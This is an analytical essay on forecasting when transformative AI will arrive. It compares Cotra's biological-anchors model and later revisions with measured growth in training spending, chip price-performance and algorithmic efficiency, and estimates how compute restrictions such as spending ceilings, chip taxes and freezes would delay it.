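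The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn ran the model with changes that mostly bring TAI closer. His best guess was a median of 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052. He gave TAI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2025 and a 75% chance by 2052. He assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.8 years, slightly more slowly than in Cotra's forecast, so the earlier date comes from the other inputs.

Hobbhahn's largest change was to assume that a transformative model would need about a third of the human brain's processing rate, rather than ten times the brain's rate, which was Cotra's median assumption. He reasoned that human learning is inefficient in ways that need not apply to machines, which can train on more data and run many copies in parallel. This change lowers the requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude, equivalent to 12 years of hardware progress at Cotra's pace. He also assumed faster algorithmic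 progress, with the compute needed for a given result halving every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and cut the combined weight of the evolution and genome anchors from 20% to 4%.

Hobbhahn moved the median 16 years earlier without making compute any cheaper, so a disagreement about the training requirement and algorithms can move the date about as far as a severe restriction would. A permanent spending freeze at $1 billion, for example, delays the effective compute that Cotra's forecast reaches in 2050 by about 12 years if algorithms keep improving and about 23 years if they have already reached their limits. Hobbhahn left regulation out of his model. He expected it, along with wars, pandemics and financial crises, to push his dates back "by a bit", but he doubted that such disruptions could still stop AI progress.

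Hobbhahn considered even his own run too confident, because it uses single values for how fast the price of compute falls and how fast algorithms improve. He would have preferred probability distributions that change over time, but the model did not include them, so he widened his personal forecast by hand and got a median of about 2041. In December 2023 he moved the median to 2030 or earlier. He also withdrew his objection to Cotra's hardware forecast. The objection had relied on chip speeds at a higher numerical precision than AI developers normally use.

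### Uncertain inputs

Matthew Barnett had raised a related objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. He thought the single values made Cotra's distribution too narrow, and that her dates were too early because she was too optimistic about chips. The price of computation had halved only about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, mainly because smaller transistors no longer brought the power savings that had once let chips run faster. He expected this pace to continue or slow further, and gave only a 20% chance to the lasting acceleration Cotra's forecast requires.

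A commenter pointed out that more uncertainty also makes early dates more likely. If spending or chips might do worse than Cotra's single values, they might also do better, which should raise the chance of TAI by 2030.

The tournament results allow a rough test of how much this matters. Giving the median inputs a weight of one half, and the most aggressive and most conservative inputs a quarter each, overweights the extremes. Even so, the average probability of TAI is 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 56% by 2100, compared with 3%, 20% and 60% for the median inputs alone. Barnett is right about the direction of the change for 2100, but the change is small because the training requirement is so much more uncertain than these inputs. His objection is stronger for anyone who is fairly sure how much compute TAI needs.

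The inputs may also depend on each other. Some people expect researchers to work harder on algorithms when hardware improves more slowly. Barnett agreed that the pressure to innovate would grow, but thought it wrong to expect faster progress, because researchers would also have less compute for testing new ideas. If he is right, the exercise combines slow hardware with algorithms that improve implausibly fast.

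Uncertainty about the inputs matters much more for estimating the effect of a restriction than for the forecast itself, because a limit has an effect only if developers would otherwise exceed it. With Cotra's settings, a spending ceiling of 0.1% of GDP begins to limit training runs in about 2035 and lowers the probability for 2050 by 5 to 6.5 percentage points. With the superforecasters' median inputs, the largest training run in 2100 costs $17 billion and the ceiling is about $240 billion, so the ceiling would have no effect this century. Someone who considered the two spending forecasts equally likely should expect the ceiling to lower the probability for 2050 by about 3 percentage points.

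## What spending, chip prices and algorithms did after 2020

Cotra and the superforecasters disagreed most about spending, and actual spending since 2020 has been much closer to Cotra's forecast. Her largest error was about algorithms, which improved far faster than she expected.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published an extended version of Cotra's model in 2023. In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI, and Scott Alexander used the results to judge Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The table compares the yearly growth Cotra assumed with the measured growth.

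| | Cotra | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training run | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 2.4 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra's 1.9 is the product of 1.4 for spending, which doubles every two years, and 1.3 for FLOP per dollar.

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, but their settings give a lower figure. His 3.6 is probably a slip, because it is the measured growth of compute alone. Crox puts Davidson's original rate at about 2.5 times a year. Davidson assumed that the world economy would grow by 3% a year, the share of it spent on computer chips by 19%, and the share of chips used for AI training by 55%. Together, these make compute grow 1.9 times a year, the same as in Cotra's forecast, and slow progress in software and hardware accounts for the rest of the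 2.5. Effective compute grew by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, almost three times the 0.37 in Cotra's settings.

### What the largest run cost

Alexander thinks Cotra came close on both spending and FLOP per dollar, and that her main omission on compute was the length of training runs. But if spending and hardware had grown at her rates, runs would have had to nearly double in length every year to explain the measured 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute.

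Cotra's definition of spending also includes the length of a run, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. By that definition, the cost of the largest run grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which is 3.6 divided by 1.3. Epoch AI's direct estimate, which Crox cites, is 2.6.

That is much faster than 1.4, but Cotra meant 1.4 only for the years after 2025. She expected a training run of at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one of $1 billion in 2025, which requires spending growth of about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, her forecast for effective compute comes to 3.7 times a year, close to Alexander's figure, though probably by coincidence. She was therefore roughly right about the pace up to 2025, but her forecast of a slowdown after that looks doubtful so far.

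Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. That is 0.4 orders of magnitude below Cotra's $1 billion and fairly close to the $300 million she considered conservative. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was $35 million, less than a tenth of that estimate, and their most aggressive figure was $70 million. GPT-4.5 also cost more than their median for 2050, about $300 million.

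The cost of the largest run in 2026 has to be extrapolated. If the cost kept growing 2.7 times a year after GPT-4.5, it passed $1 billion around the end of 2025 and reached about $2.4 billion by late 2026. Another estimate assumes that the largest run takes the same share of OpenAI's compute spending as GPT-4.5 did in 2024, which was about 6% of roughly $7 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the same share of that is about $2.9 billion. Cotra's forecast for late 2026 is a little under $2 billion, so on either estimate developers have caught up with it.

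Both extrapolations could be too high, because a new model does not always need a larger training run than the last. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-4 but less than GPT-4.5. Earlier models in the series had each used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. OpenAI had found other uses for its chips. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers, and another was letting models reason for longer when they answer a question.

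Total spending on compute has grown faster than the cost of single runs. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Cotra's willingness-to-spend estimate covers only the final training run, so it leaves out most of this money. Final runs account for a minority of what developers spend on compute for research and development, according to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and developers also need chips to serve their customers.

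### What a dollar bought

Cotra's hardware forecast held up best. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, so that a dollar would buy 32% more each year. Crox gives 35% to 60% from Epoch AI's data, depending on the years compared, while an older Epoch AI trend for the best graphics chips gives 26%. These rates correspond to halving times of 1.5 to 3 years. The superforecasters' median halving time, 4.1 years, is longer than any of these.

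The level of FLOP per dollar is harder to judge than its growth rate. Cotra first assumed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2025, then corrected this to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2022. Epoch AI's estimate for the most cost-effective chip on the market, 4.2 × 10¹⁸, supports the correction.

GPT-4.5, however, suggests that Cotra's original figure may have been the better one for the cost of a training run. OpenAI spent $400 million to train the model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so each dollar bought at least 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. To match the corrected figure, the run would have needed 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, fifteen times that lower bound, which seems unlikely. The best chip's price-performance is probably too optimistic a guide to a real run, because chips work below their theoretical speed and developers also pay for networks, buildings and electricity.

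FLOP per dollar also omits memory and communication between chips, which affect how useful a chip is. Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 that accounts for both. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. So far, chipmakers seem to be adding memory and communication capacity quickly enough to keep up with Cotra's forecast, though the reader who worried that memory would improve too slowly had a reasonable concern.

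### Why algorithms were so far off

If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given result halves every 7 or 8 months. Cotra assumed it would halve every 2 to 3.5 years.

She had little evidence about the rate of algorithmic progress. The study of image classifiers found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, and cited a halving time of 13 months for software that solves a certain class of optimisation problems. Paul Christiano told her that a 2013 study of six areas of computing was consistent with anything from 13 to 36 months. She lengthened these times because she expected narrow benchmarks to overstate progress towards TAI.

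Alexander argues that the bias went the other way. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements for it. The methods behind the most advanced AI systems could still improve a lot.

Cotra's caution explains only about a third of the gap, in orders of magnitude, between the efficiency growth she assumed and the measured rate. If she had used the 16-month halving time unchanged, efficiency in her model would have grown by a factor of 1.7 a year. The other two thirds of the gap come from the difference between image classifiers and later AI systems, and she had no data in 2020 that would have shown this difference.

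The measured rate is uncertain. Epoch AI had few data points, combined results from different tests and could not fully separate better algorithms from better training data. Some adjustments help only one family of models. But the measurements can also miss progress. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, does worse than older designs at small scale but better at large scale. Crox considered the doubts serious enough to assume growth of only 1.5 times a year in his conservative scenario.

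In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson illustrated effective compute by saying that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. At the measured rate, it would be worth more than 240.

Cotra also limited the total gain from algorithms, and these limits now look too low. If the measured rate applies to TAI, the gain reached the 2 OOMs she allowed for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors in 2024, and in 2026 it reached the 3 OOMs she allowed for the genome and medium-horizon anchors. The methods that reduce the compute that language models need may do less for TAI, as Cotra suspected, but there is no sign in the record that algorithmic progress is about to stop.

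### The forecast with better inputs

According to Alexander, correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to the dates people in the field now consider likely. This is true only if the correction also removes her limits. The table shows when the largest run would meet each anchor's median requirement, using her 2020 spending and hardware assumptions and the same simplified arithmetic as before.

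| Anchor | Cotra's algorithms | 3 times a year, her limits kept | 3 times a year, no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | before 2025 | before 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2038 | 2038 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2041 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2043 | 2043 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2055 | 2036 |
| Evolution | 2077 | 2077 | 2041 |

With the limits in place, faster algorithmic progress does not change the dates for the three most demanding anchors, because even at Cotra's slower pace algorithms reach their limits before the anchors' median compute requirements become affordable. Without the limits, faster progress makes the date for the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, eleven years earlier.

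If the forecast also uses the measured growth of compute and starts from GPT-4.5 at 10²⁶ FLOP, the medium-horizon median is about 2031. That is only a year earlier than without these changes, which supports Alexander's view that algorithms were the most important input.

Crox made two changes in his update of Davidson's model. Faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the date at which AI could do all economically valuable work from 2040 to late 2034. He also cut the training requirement, using 2022 algorithms, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research and development. That cut alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. His overall estimate of around 2030 therefore depends as much on a judgement about existing systems as on measured growth, although Alexander writes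 that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence once it uses Epoch AI's numbers.

The training requirement is harder to check directly than the other inputs. Alexander thinks the shortest horizon is already ruled out, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, but have not transformed the world. However, Cotra's horizon length refers to how long feedback takes during training. Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next piece of text, which gives feedback almost at once, and the resulting models can do work that takes a person hours. This is some evidence that short training horizons are enough, which would lower the requirement.

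The lifetime anchor has held up worse. At the measured rate of algorithmic progress, GPT-4.5 had more than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute. That is above the anchor's median of 10²⁸, yet GPT-4.5 was not transformative. Cotra had already raised the anchor once to account for a similar failure.

### One percent of GDP

If US GDP has grown 3% a year since 2021, Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP is about $270 billion in 2026, or somewhat more with inflation. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year, more than twice the ceiling. Epoch AI describes worldwide investment in AI as approaching $1 trillion a year. A training run costing $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion would be only about 1% of the ceiling.

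These amounts differ so much because most of the investment never reaches a single training run. It pays for data centres that will operate for years, and Axios notes that some of it goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity. Many companies share the compute, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to the developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI's $50 billion is about 7% of the cloud companies' investment. If one run takes 6% of OpenAI's amount, the same share GPT-4.5 took in 2024, it costs about 0.4% of what the cloud companies invest.

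A run also occupies its chips for only a few months. If a developer uses a $30 billion data centre for three months and the equipment lasts five years, the run uses up about $1.5 billion of the data centre's value, although someone had to raise the full $30 billion first. A legal limit on the cost of training runs and a limit on investment in data centres would therefore need very different dollar amounts to have the same effect.

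At the measured growth rate, the largest run would reach Cotra's ceiling in late 2031 instead of 2043. It would reach a ceiling of 0.1% of GDP, about $30 billion, in early 2029 instead of 2035. Crox, however, assumed that compute growth would slow from 4 times a year to about 2.5 times by 2030, because otherwise each developer would need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Whether supply already sets a ceiling

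Developers already want more compute than they can get. Axios reports that even record investment doesn't buy enough to meet demand, and Epoch AI's November 2026 overview of AI chips also reports that demand exceeds supply. Chips and software are becoming more efficient, but people are using AI so much more that total spending keeps rising.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at Anthropic's data-centre plans and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of compute. The largest developers are planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits, so they depend on investors and partners staying willing to fund them. That willingness has limits. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares.

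The shortage is different from the ceiling in Cotra's model, because supply keeps growing quickly. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its specialised AI chips, shipped twice as much computing capacity in those chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, training runs can grow at the same pace without taking a larger share of it. They can also grow faster for years, because the largest run uses a small share of the total. A developer who wants a bigger run has to take chips away from other research or from paying customers, which makes the run more expensive but not impossible.

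Crox roughly estimates that energy supply could begin to block larger training runs at around 10²⁹ FLOP, chip production and training data at 10³⁰, and communication within data centres at 10³¹. If compute grows 3.6 times a year from 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, runs will reach the first of these limits around mid-2030. After that, a spending limit might have no effect because developers could not use the money anyway.

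During a shortage, a chip tax also does little to reduce the compute developers end up with. Buyers are competing for a fixed number of chips, so the price depends on what they are willing to pay, and the tax comes partly out of the chipmaker's profit. A limit on chip factories would have a stronger effect because it would restrict the input that is already scarce.

### The delays with measured rates

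The delay rule divides the OOMs lost under a restriction by the OOMs that effective compute still gains each year. At the measured rates, spending adds 0.44 OOMs a year, hardware 0.12 and algorithms 0.48. (The figure for hardware is Cotra's, which is close to the measurements.)

Once spending reaches a ceiling of 1% of GDP, hardware, algorithms and GDP growth together add 0.61 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute a year. A ceiling ten times lower removes one OOM, which causes a delay of 1.6 years, compared with 4.3 years at Cotra's rates. A 100% chip tax removes at most 0.30 OOMs. Developers make that up in about 3.5 months while spending is still growing, instead of the earlier 10, and in 6 months once spending levels off, instead of 15.

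The next table assumes that a restriction starts at the beginning of 2027 and that TAI needs the effective compute that would be available at the beginning of 2030 without the restriction. Delays are in years.

| Change from 2027 on | Cotra's rates | Measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% chip tax | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Price of compute halves every 5 years | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Price-performance frozen | 1.4 | 0.4 |
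| Spending ceiling of 0.1% of GDP | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spending frozen | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spending and price-performance frozen | 8.1 | 3.5 |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay because it makes up for lost compute sooner. A developer with a tenth of the usual compute can reach the same result once algorithms are ten times as efficient. Without improvements in hardware or increases in spending, that takes ten years at Cotra's rate but only 2.1 years at the measured rate.

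The spending freeze is an exception, because the cost of training runs has also grown faster than the rate Cotra assumed for the years after 2025. A freeze now prevents more growth each year, which slightly outweighs the help from better algorithms. Faster spending growth also means that developers reach the lower ceiling before 2030, so that ceiling causes a delay in this table. If TAI is only a few years away, limiting spending therefore still achieves much more than limiting chip improvement.

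The speed of algorithmic progress hardly changes a restriction's effect on the probability for a fixed year. Losing one order of magnitude of compute still lowers the probability by about 5 to 6.5 percentage points, because faster progress does not make the training requirement less uncertain. But with spending still growing, the probability now recovers in about one year, compared with 2.7 years at Cotra's rates.

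Her limits on algorithmic progress would undo most of this. If algorithms stopped improving, a tenfold lower ceiling would again cause a delay of 7.5 years. However, Alexander recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who criticised Cotra's approach, arguing that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a different approach first. No such approach had appeared by early 2026, but a restriction lasting decades would give researchers more time to find one. The delays of 50 years or more calculated from Cotra's settings are therefore doubtful even if governments could keep the restrictions in place.

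All the delays at measured rates assume that algorithms continue to improve threefold every year under the restriction. This assumption matters most when both spending and price-performance are frozen, because the delay of 3.5 years is right only if researchers make discoveries as quickly as before while their largest training runs stop growing.

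## Models in which algorithmic progress also needs compute

In Cotra's formula, algorithms improve at a fixed rate regardless of how much compute is available. This causes little error in a forecast that assumes no restriction on compute, because compute and algorithms have grown together and the measured rate of algorithmic progress already reflects the compute that researchers had. It can cause large errors in a forecast that assumes a restriction, because researchers test many of their ideas by training models and could run fewer of these tests if chips were scarce.

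*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while final training runs took only 10%.

### Algorithms that depend on experiments

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) replaces the fixed rate of algorithmic progress with a standard equation from the economics of innovation. It forecasts the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the system completes successfully half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every 7 months, while compute for research and development also grew exponentially.

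Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises. If E keeps growing exponentially, the two effects eventually balance, and the growth rate of algorithms settles at

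g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

where g_E is the growth rate of experiment compute. At the growth rates of recent years, this takes a matter of months.

Halving the growth of experiment compute therefore halves the rate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, so the growth of training compute also halves. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, they infer that under F, a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon.

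Cotra's formula gives a much smaller effect. At the measured rates, spending and hardware together add 0.56 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, and algorithms add 0.48. If a policy halved the growth of compute and algorithmic progress continued at the same rate, effective compute would grow 27% more slowly, and a level of effective compute three years away would arrive 1.1 years late. If the rate of algorithmic progress also halved, it would arrive three years late.

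The paper assumes that experiment compute is the only input that limits research, partly because this keeps the mathematics simple. One variant adds human researchers and gives them two thirds of the weight in research effort. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then lowers time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute and so account for little of the past growth in the time horizon.

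A complete freeze on compute would slow progress more severely. Under the variant's figures, if compute had been growing at the measured 3.6-fold a year before the freeze, time horizons would eventually grow at roughly a seventh of their former rate. Without researchers' contribution, growth would gradually fade towards zero. If β is 1, for example, a constant supply of experiment compute adds the same absolute amount to A every year, so algorithms that had been tripling in efficiency each year would improve 4.3-fold in three years instead of 27-fold.

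### The check on Llama and Qwen

One test of the first equation is to plot time horizon against training compute, with both on logarithmic scales. Models that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line, and the slope should be the same for different families of models.

Whitfill and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in size but little in training method. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. When they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across about four orders of magnitude of compute.

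The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which is not the best use of compute for the biggest model. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. The estimated slope means that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. It also implies that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, close to the measured threefold rate, but the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

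The paper does not treat this check as decisive, since it covers only two families and the line may not stay straight. The check also tests only the first equation. The effect of a restriction depends mainly on whether researchers with fewer chips would find improvements more slowly, and the comparison cannot show this because algorithms are the same throughout each family.

### Delays from OpenAI's spending plans

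To estimate delays, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research and development compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years up to 2030, they used the company's spending projections, which The Information had reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They extended the 2029–2030 growth rate to later years and assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving as before.

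AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Easier milestones are delayed less because AI mostly reaches them before the slowdown. One-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive only two years late. But the bend in the line may be a sign that extra compute brings diminishing gains. If so, the delay for one-week tasks also grows to seven years.

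The slowdown in this scenario comes from a company's budget rather than government restrictions, but a law that slowed compute growth by the same amount would have the same effect in the model. Slower compute growth can cause long delays even if growth doesn't stop, because the shortfalls in chips and algorithmic progress both accumulate.

### A freeze at the start of 2027

The AI Futures Model, built by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also makes algorithmic progress depend on experiment compute, but it includes research labour, some of which AI systems can supply. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. With one developer's settings, the automated coder arrives in 2030, or in 2039 if training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027.

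A member of the team reconstructed the result by hand. The model assumes, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year and staff about twofold, and the team expected both growth rates to slow by 2030. Under these assumptions, experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort.

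A freeze on compute eventually slows algorithmic progress to 30% of its normal pace. The slowdown is gradual because researchers keep the chips they have and at first miss only the few extra ones they would have received. Over the first 12 years, algorithms improve at roughly half their normal speed on average. Before the freeze, growth in compute supplied about half of all progress and better algorithms supplied the rest. With no growth in compute and algorithms improving at half speed, overall progress falls to about a quarter of its normal rate, so three years of progress takes 12.

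The same adjustment is easy to make in the biological-anchors arithmetic. The table shows how much freezing both spending and price-performance at the start of 2027 would delay a level of AI that would otherwise arrive around 2030.

| Calculation | Delay in years |
|---|---|
| Cotra's rates, algorithms unaffected | 8.1 |
| Measured rates, algorithms unaffected | 3.5 |
| Measured rates, algorithms at half speed | 10 |
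| AI Futures Model, automated coder | 9 |

At measured rates, slowing algorithmic progress almost triples the delay and brings it close to the AI Futures result. The two results are not independent, because the half-speed figure comes from the AI Futures Model. They also use different milestones, and an automated coder is a lower bar than TAI. Still, the comparison shows that most of the gap between 3.5 and 9 years comes from the assumption about algorithms. Cotra's original rates also give a long delay, but only because she expected algorithms to improve slowly even without a restriction.

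Assuming a fixed rate of algorithmic progress causes less error when the freeze comes late. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, about a year later than it would without the freeze. The biological-anchors arithmetic, with algorithmic progress unaffected, gives a delay of 1.4 years. By the start of 2029, developers have two more years' worth of chips, which they keep after the freeze. The milestone is also close enough by then that the experiments they can't run have little effect on when it arrives.

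For the same reason, the effect on the probability for a fixed year is smaller than the effect on the delay. A freeze from 2027 removes 1.7 OOMs of compute by 2030, which lowers Cotra's probability by 8 to 11 percentage points under the earlier rule. Halving the rate of algorithmic progress would remove at most another 0.7 OOMs, or about 4 or 5 points. Slower research would also leave developers with worse algorithms if a government later lifted the freeze, whereas in Cotra's formula lifting it restores the original forecast.

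### Takeoff with a tenth of the compute

Another analysis uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model to estimate how compute affects the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI systems that have automated AI research become far more capable than people. It compares two companies that reach the same milestone. One keeps its compute and staff at their current level, while the other loses 90% of its research and training compute and stays at that lower level. The second company's takeoff is about 6 times slower in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

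In this version of the model, capability builds up as a company trains, and each FLOP counts at the efficiency of the algorithms in use at the time. A better algorithm makes future training more productive but does not improve training that has already happened. Immediately after the cut, progress is therefore ten times slower. It then recovers partly, because algorithms keep improving, until capability grows at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency. The lasting slowdown N follows from the model's equations:

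N = k^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

Here k is the factor by which research effort falls, and β again measures how much harder ideas become to find. N equals k if ideas get no harder to find, and approaches 10 if they get harder very quickly. For example, if k is 2.5 and β is 1, N is 5, so takeoff is 5 times slower.

The figure of 6 measures how fast AI improves after automation has begun, not when it begins, so it would be a mistake to multiply the time until Cotra's median date by 6. The baseline for the figure is also a company whose compute stays constant, rather than one that keeps buying more chips. When the analysis applied the cut two years before the automated coder arrived, the median slowdown was about 5.

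In Cotra's formula, the same tenfold cut in compute sets progress back by 2.1 years, after which it continues at its old speed. This assumes that compute stays constant over time, at either the full or the reduced level, and that algorithms triple in efficiency each year. In the takeoff analysis, by contrast, the company progresses more slowly for as long as the cut lasts, because it also has less compute for research.

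### Improvements that need large training runs

A compute restriction can also reduce the value of discoveries researchers have already made. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in language model efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to perform equally well. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. Adding published estimates for others still left the total below 100-fold at small scale.

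Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. This switch and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in orders of magnitude.

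The result is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters and is sensitive to the measured slope. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out the later gains from reinforcement learning. But if the pattern has continued, a limit on the size of training runs also reduces the benefit of better algorithms. The limit could keep researchers from noticing a good idea, since an improvement that matters at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test.

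Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Once algorithmic efficiency A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training runs grow. But there may be another reason why the known improvements favour large runs. Companies kept paying for larger runs, so researchers had every reason to look for methods that worked well in them. Under a lasting limit they would have reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, and nobody knows how many they would find. Historical data cannot settle this, because, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, compute and software improved together.

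### Whether scarcity would speed up research

One forum participant guessed that a ban on training runs above $10 million would bring advanced AI slightly sooner. Another expected hardly any effect in either direction. The second participant thought most research groups already had enough compute to make important discoveries, and only researchers at the big companies had so much that it distracted them.

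The best evidence for this side comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogs 36 innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute their inventors used. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have allowed about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no operations, in many cases because they produce the same result more efficiently and so can be tested without a full training run. The inventors of the transformer used eight GPUs with about 1% of the combined computing speed of eight H100s.

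*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as a sign that developers with limited hardware can come close to the most capable models. Barnett adds that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, abandon poor ideas sooner and look for innovations that suit small systems.

His estimates leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and work that companies never published. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number of operations also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation of this kind in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100 chips. Compute limits that would have had little effect on past research could therefore slow future research considerably.

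The transformer also shows how these findings fit with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Developing it took little compute, but much of its advantage appeared only in far larger training runs, so a limit on compute would have reduced the gain from the transformer without preventing its development.

Even on Barnett's figures, losing half of the innovations would slow algorithmic progress. A ban would bring TAI closer only if algorithmic progress sped up by more than enough to replace the lost compute. If spending on the largest run would otherwise keep growing from about $2.4 billion in late 2026, a $10 million limit from the start of 2027 would reduce the size of the largest run by 3.7 OOMs by 2030. Algorithms would have to become about 50 times more efficient every year, instead of 3 times, to make up the difference. The guess about the $10 million ban dates from around the time of the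 first US chip controls in October 2022, when the largest runs probably cost only tens of millions of dollars and the ban would have removed much less compute. Today such a ban looks very unlikely to shorten timelines.

The argument is more convincing as a warning about how long a restriction can work. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable once a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year without needing more compute, the 3.5-year delay from the freeze shrinks to 1.7 years, and at 60-fold a year it shrinks to less than one year.

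### Researchers as a substitute for chips

Developers with too few chips could hire more researchers to plan each experiment better. How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, which measures how strongly companies shift from one to the other when their relative prices change. More labour can largely make up for missing compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, research eventually stalls for lack of compute, however many people work on it.

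Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that labour could replace compute fairly easily. But models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the latest model needed more compute. When they instead counted how many such experiments a company could run, the estimate was about zero, which implies that labour could hardly replace compute.

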